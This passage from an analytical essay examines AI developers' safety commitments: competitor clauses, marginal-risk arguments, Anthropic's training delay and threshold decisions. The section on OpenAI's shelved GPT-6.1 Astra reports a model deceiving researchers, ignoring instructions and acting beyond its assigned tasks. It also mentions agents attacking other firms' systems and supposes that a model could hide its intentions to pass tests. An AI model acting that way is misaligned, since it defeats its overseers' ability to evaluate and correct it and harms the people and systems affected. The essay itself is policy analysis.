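To relax its requirements under this clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

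### What the competitor clauses do

Anthropic's strictest promise applies when it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is close to catastrophic precaution with the burden of proof on the developer. But the promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

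That condition may rarely hold. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that would be at its discretion.

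All three clauses depend on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what others would create anyway. Minimax regret likewise excludes losses that no option could prevent.

The reasoning becomes less convincing when every company uses it. If five companies each create an independent 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 14 percent. Each company can argue that its own withdrawal would remove less than 3 percentage points, because the other four already create a risk of more than 11 percent. The same problem of many small steps arises with successive models. The danger from a rival is also partly avoidable if the other companies' work is one of its reasons for continuing.

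Anthropic has added some protection against misuse of the argument. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for continuing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must both approve the decision. These steps make the argument harder to use casually, but they set no limit on total risk.

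### A release that OpenAI stopped

The clearest example of a safety standard stopping a model came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) draws on the Wall Street Journal and reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) says the bar was the company's standards for alignment tests.

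The company acted on warning signs without waiting for serious harm, and gave up the early release of a model that it expected to be much better at working unaided. Both facts fit precaution, but an ordinary business calculation could have led to the same decision. Customers have little use for an assistant that deceives them, and OpenAI was already facing public anger over its agents' attack on other companies' systems that summer.

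The reported failures concerned how the model behaved, whereas a capability threshold is about what a model can do. A model that passed the behavior tests by hiding its intentions would have met the same standard. Shelving the release protects customers, but OpenAI kept the trained model, so the decision does not remove any danger from the model working inside the company. The day after the cancellation, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's pacing sometimes included not training a model at all, which would address that danger more directly.

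Anthropic has also slowed down, though no known accident forced it to. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on November 19 that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

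In the running example, a year's delay loses 5 points, so a six-week delay loses about 0.6. The six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of danger by about 0.05 percentage points, so justifying it requires no special decision rule. The calculation leaves out what a company loses to competitors, which may be the larger loss for Anthropic.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

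At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The company must get an outside review of any report that covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot block a model.

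Applying the AI research threshold requires a lot of judgment. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, research automation is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration looks likely. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

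Someone must therefore estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stays constant or slows. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. But a worried observer could see the same facts as a sign that AI already does much of the research work. In February, Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

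It matters who makes that judgment because, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, mildly reassuring evidence can lead a developer to continue against the public interest. But governments do not automatically judge better. In the United States, officials working from an unpublished framework can delay a release for reasons outsiders cannot examine. The EU's arrangement is more open. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and the Commission must give reasons if it designates a model. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. A body with that power could apply catastrophic precaution even when a company had calculated that it should go ahead.
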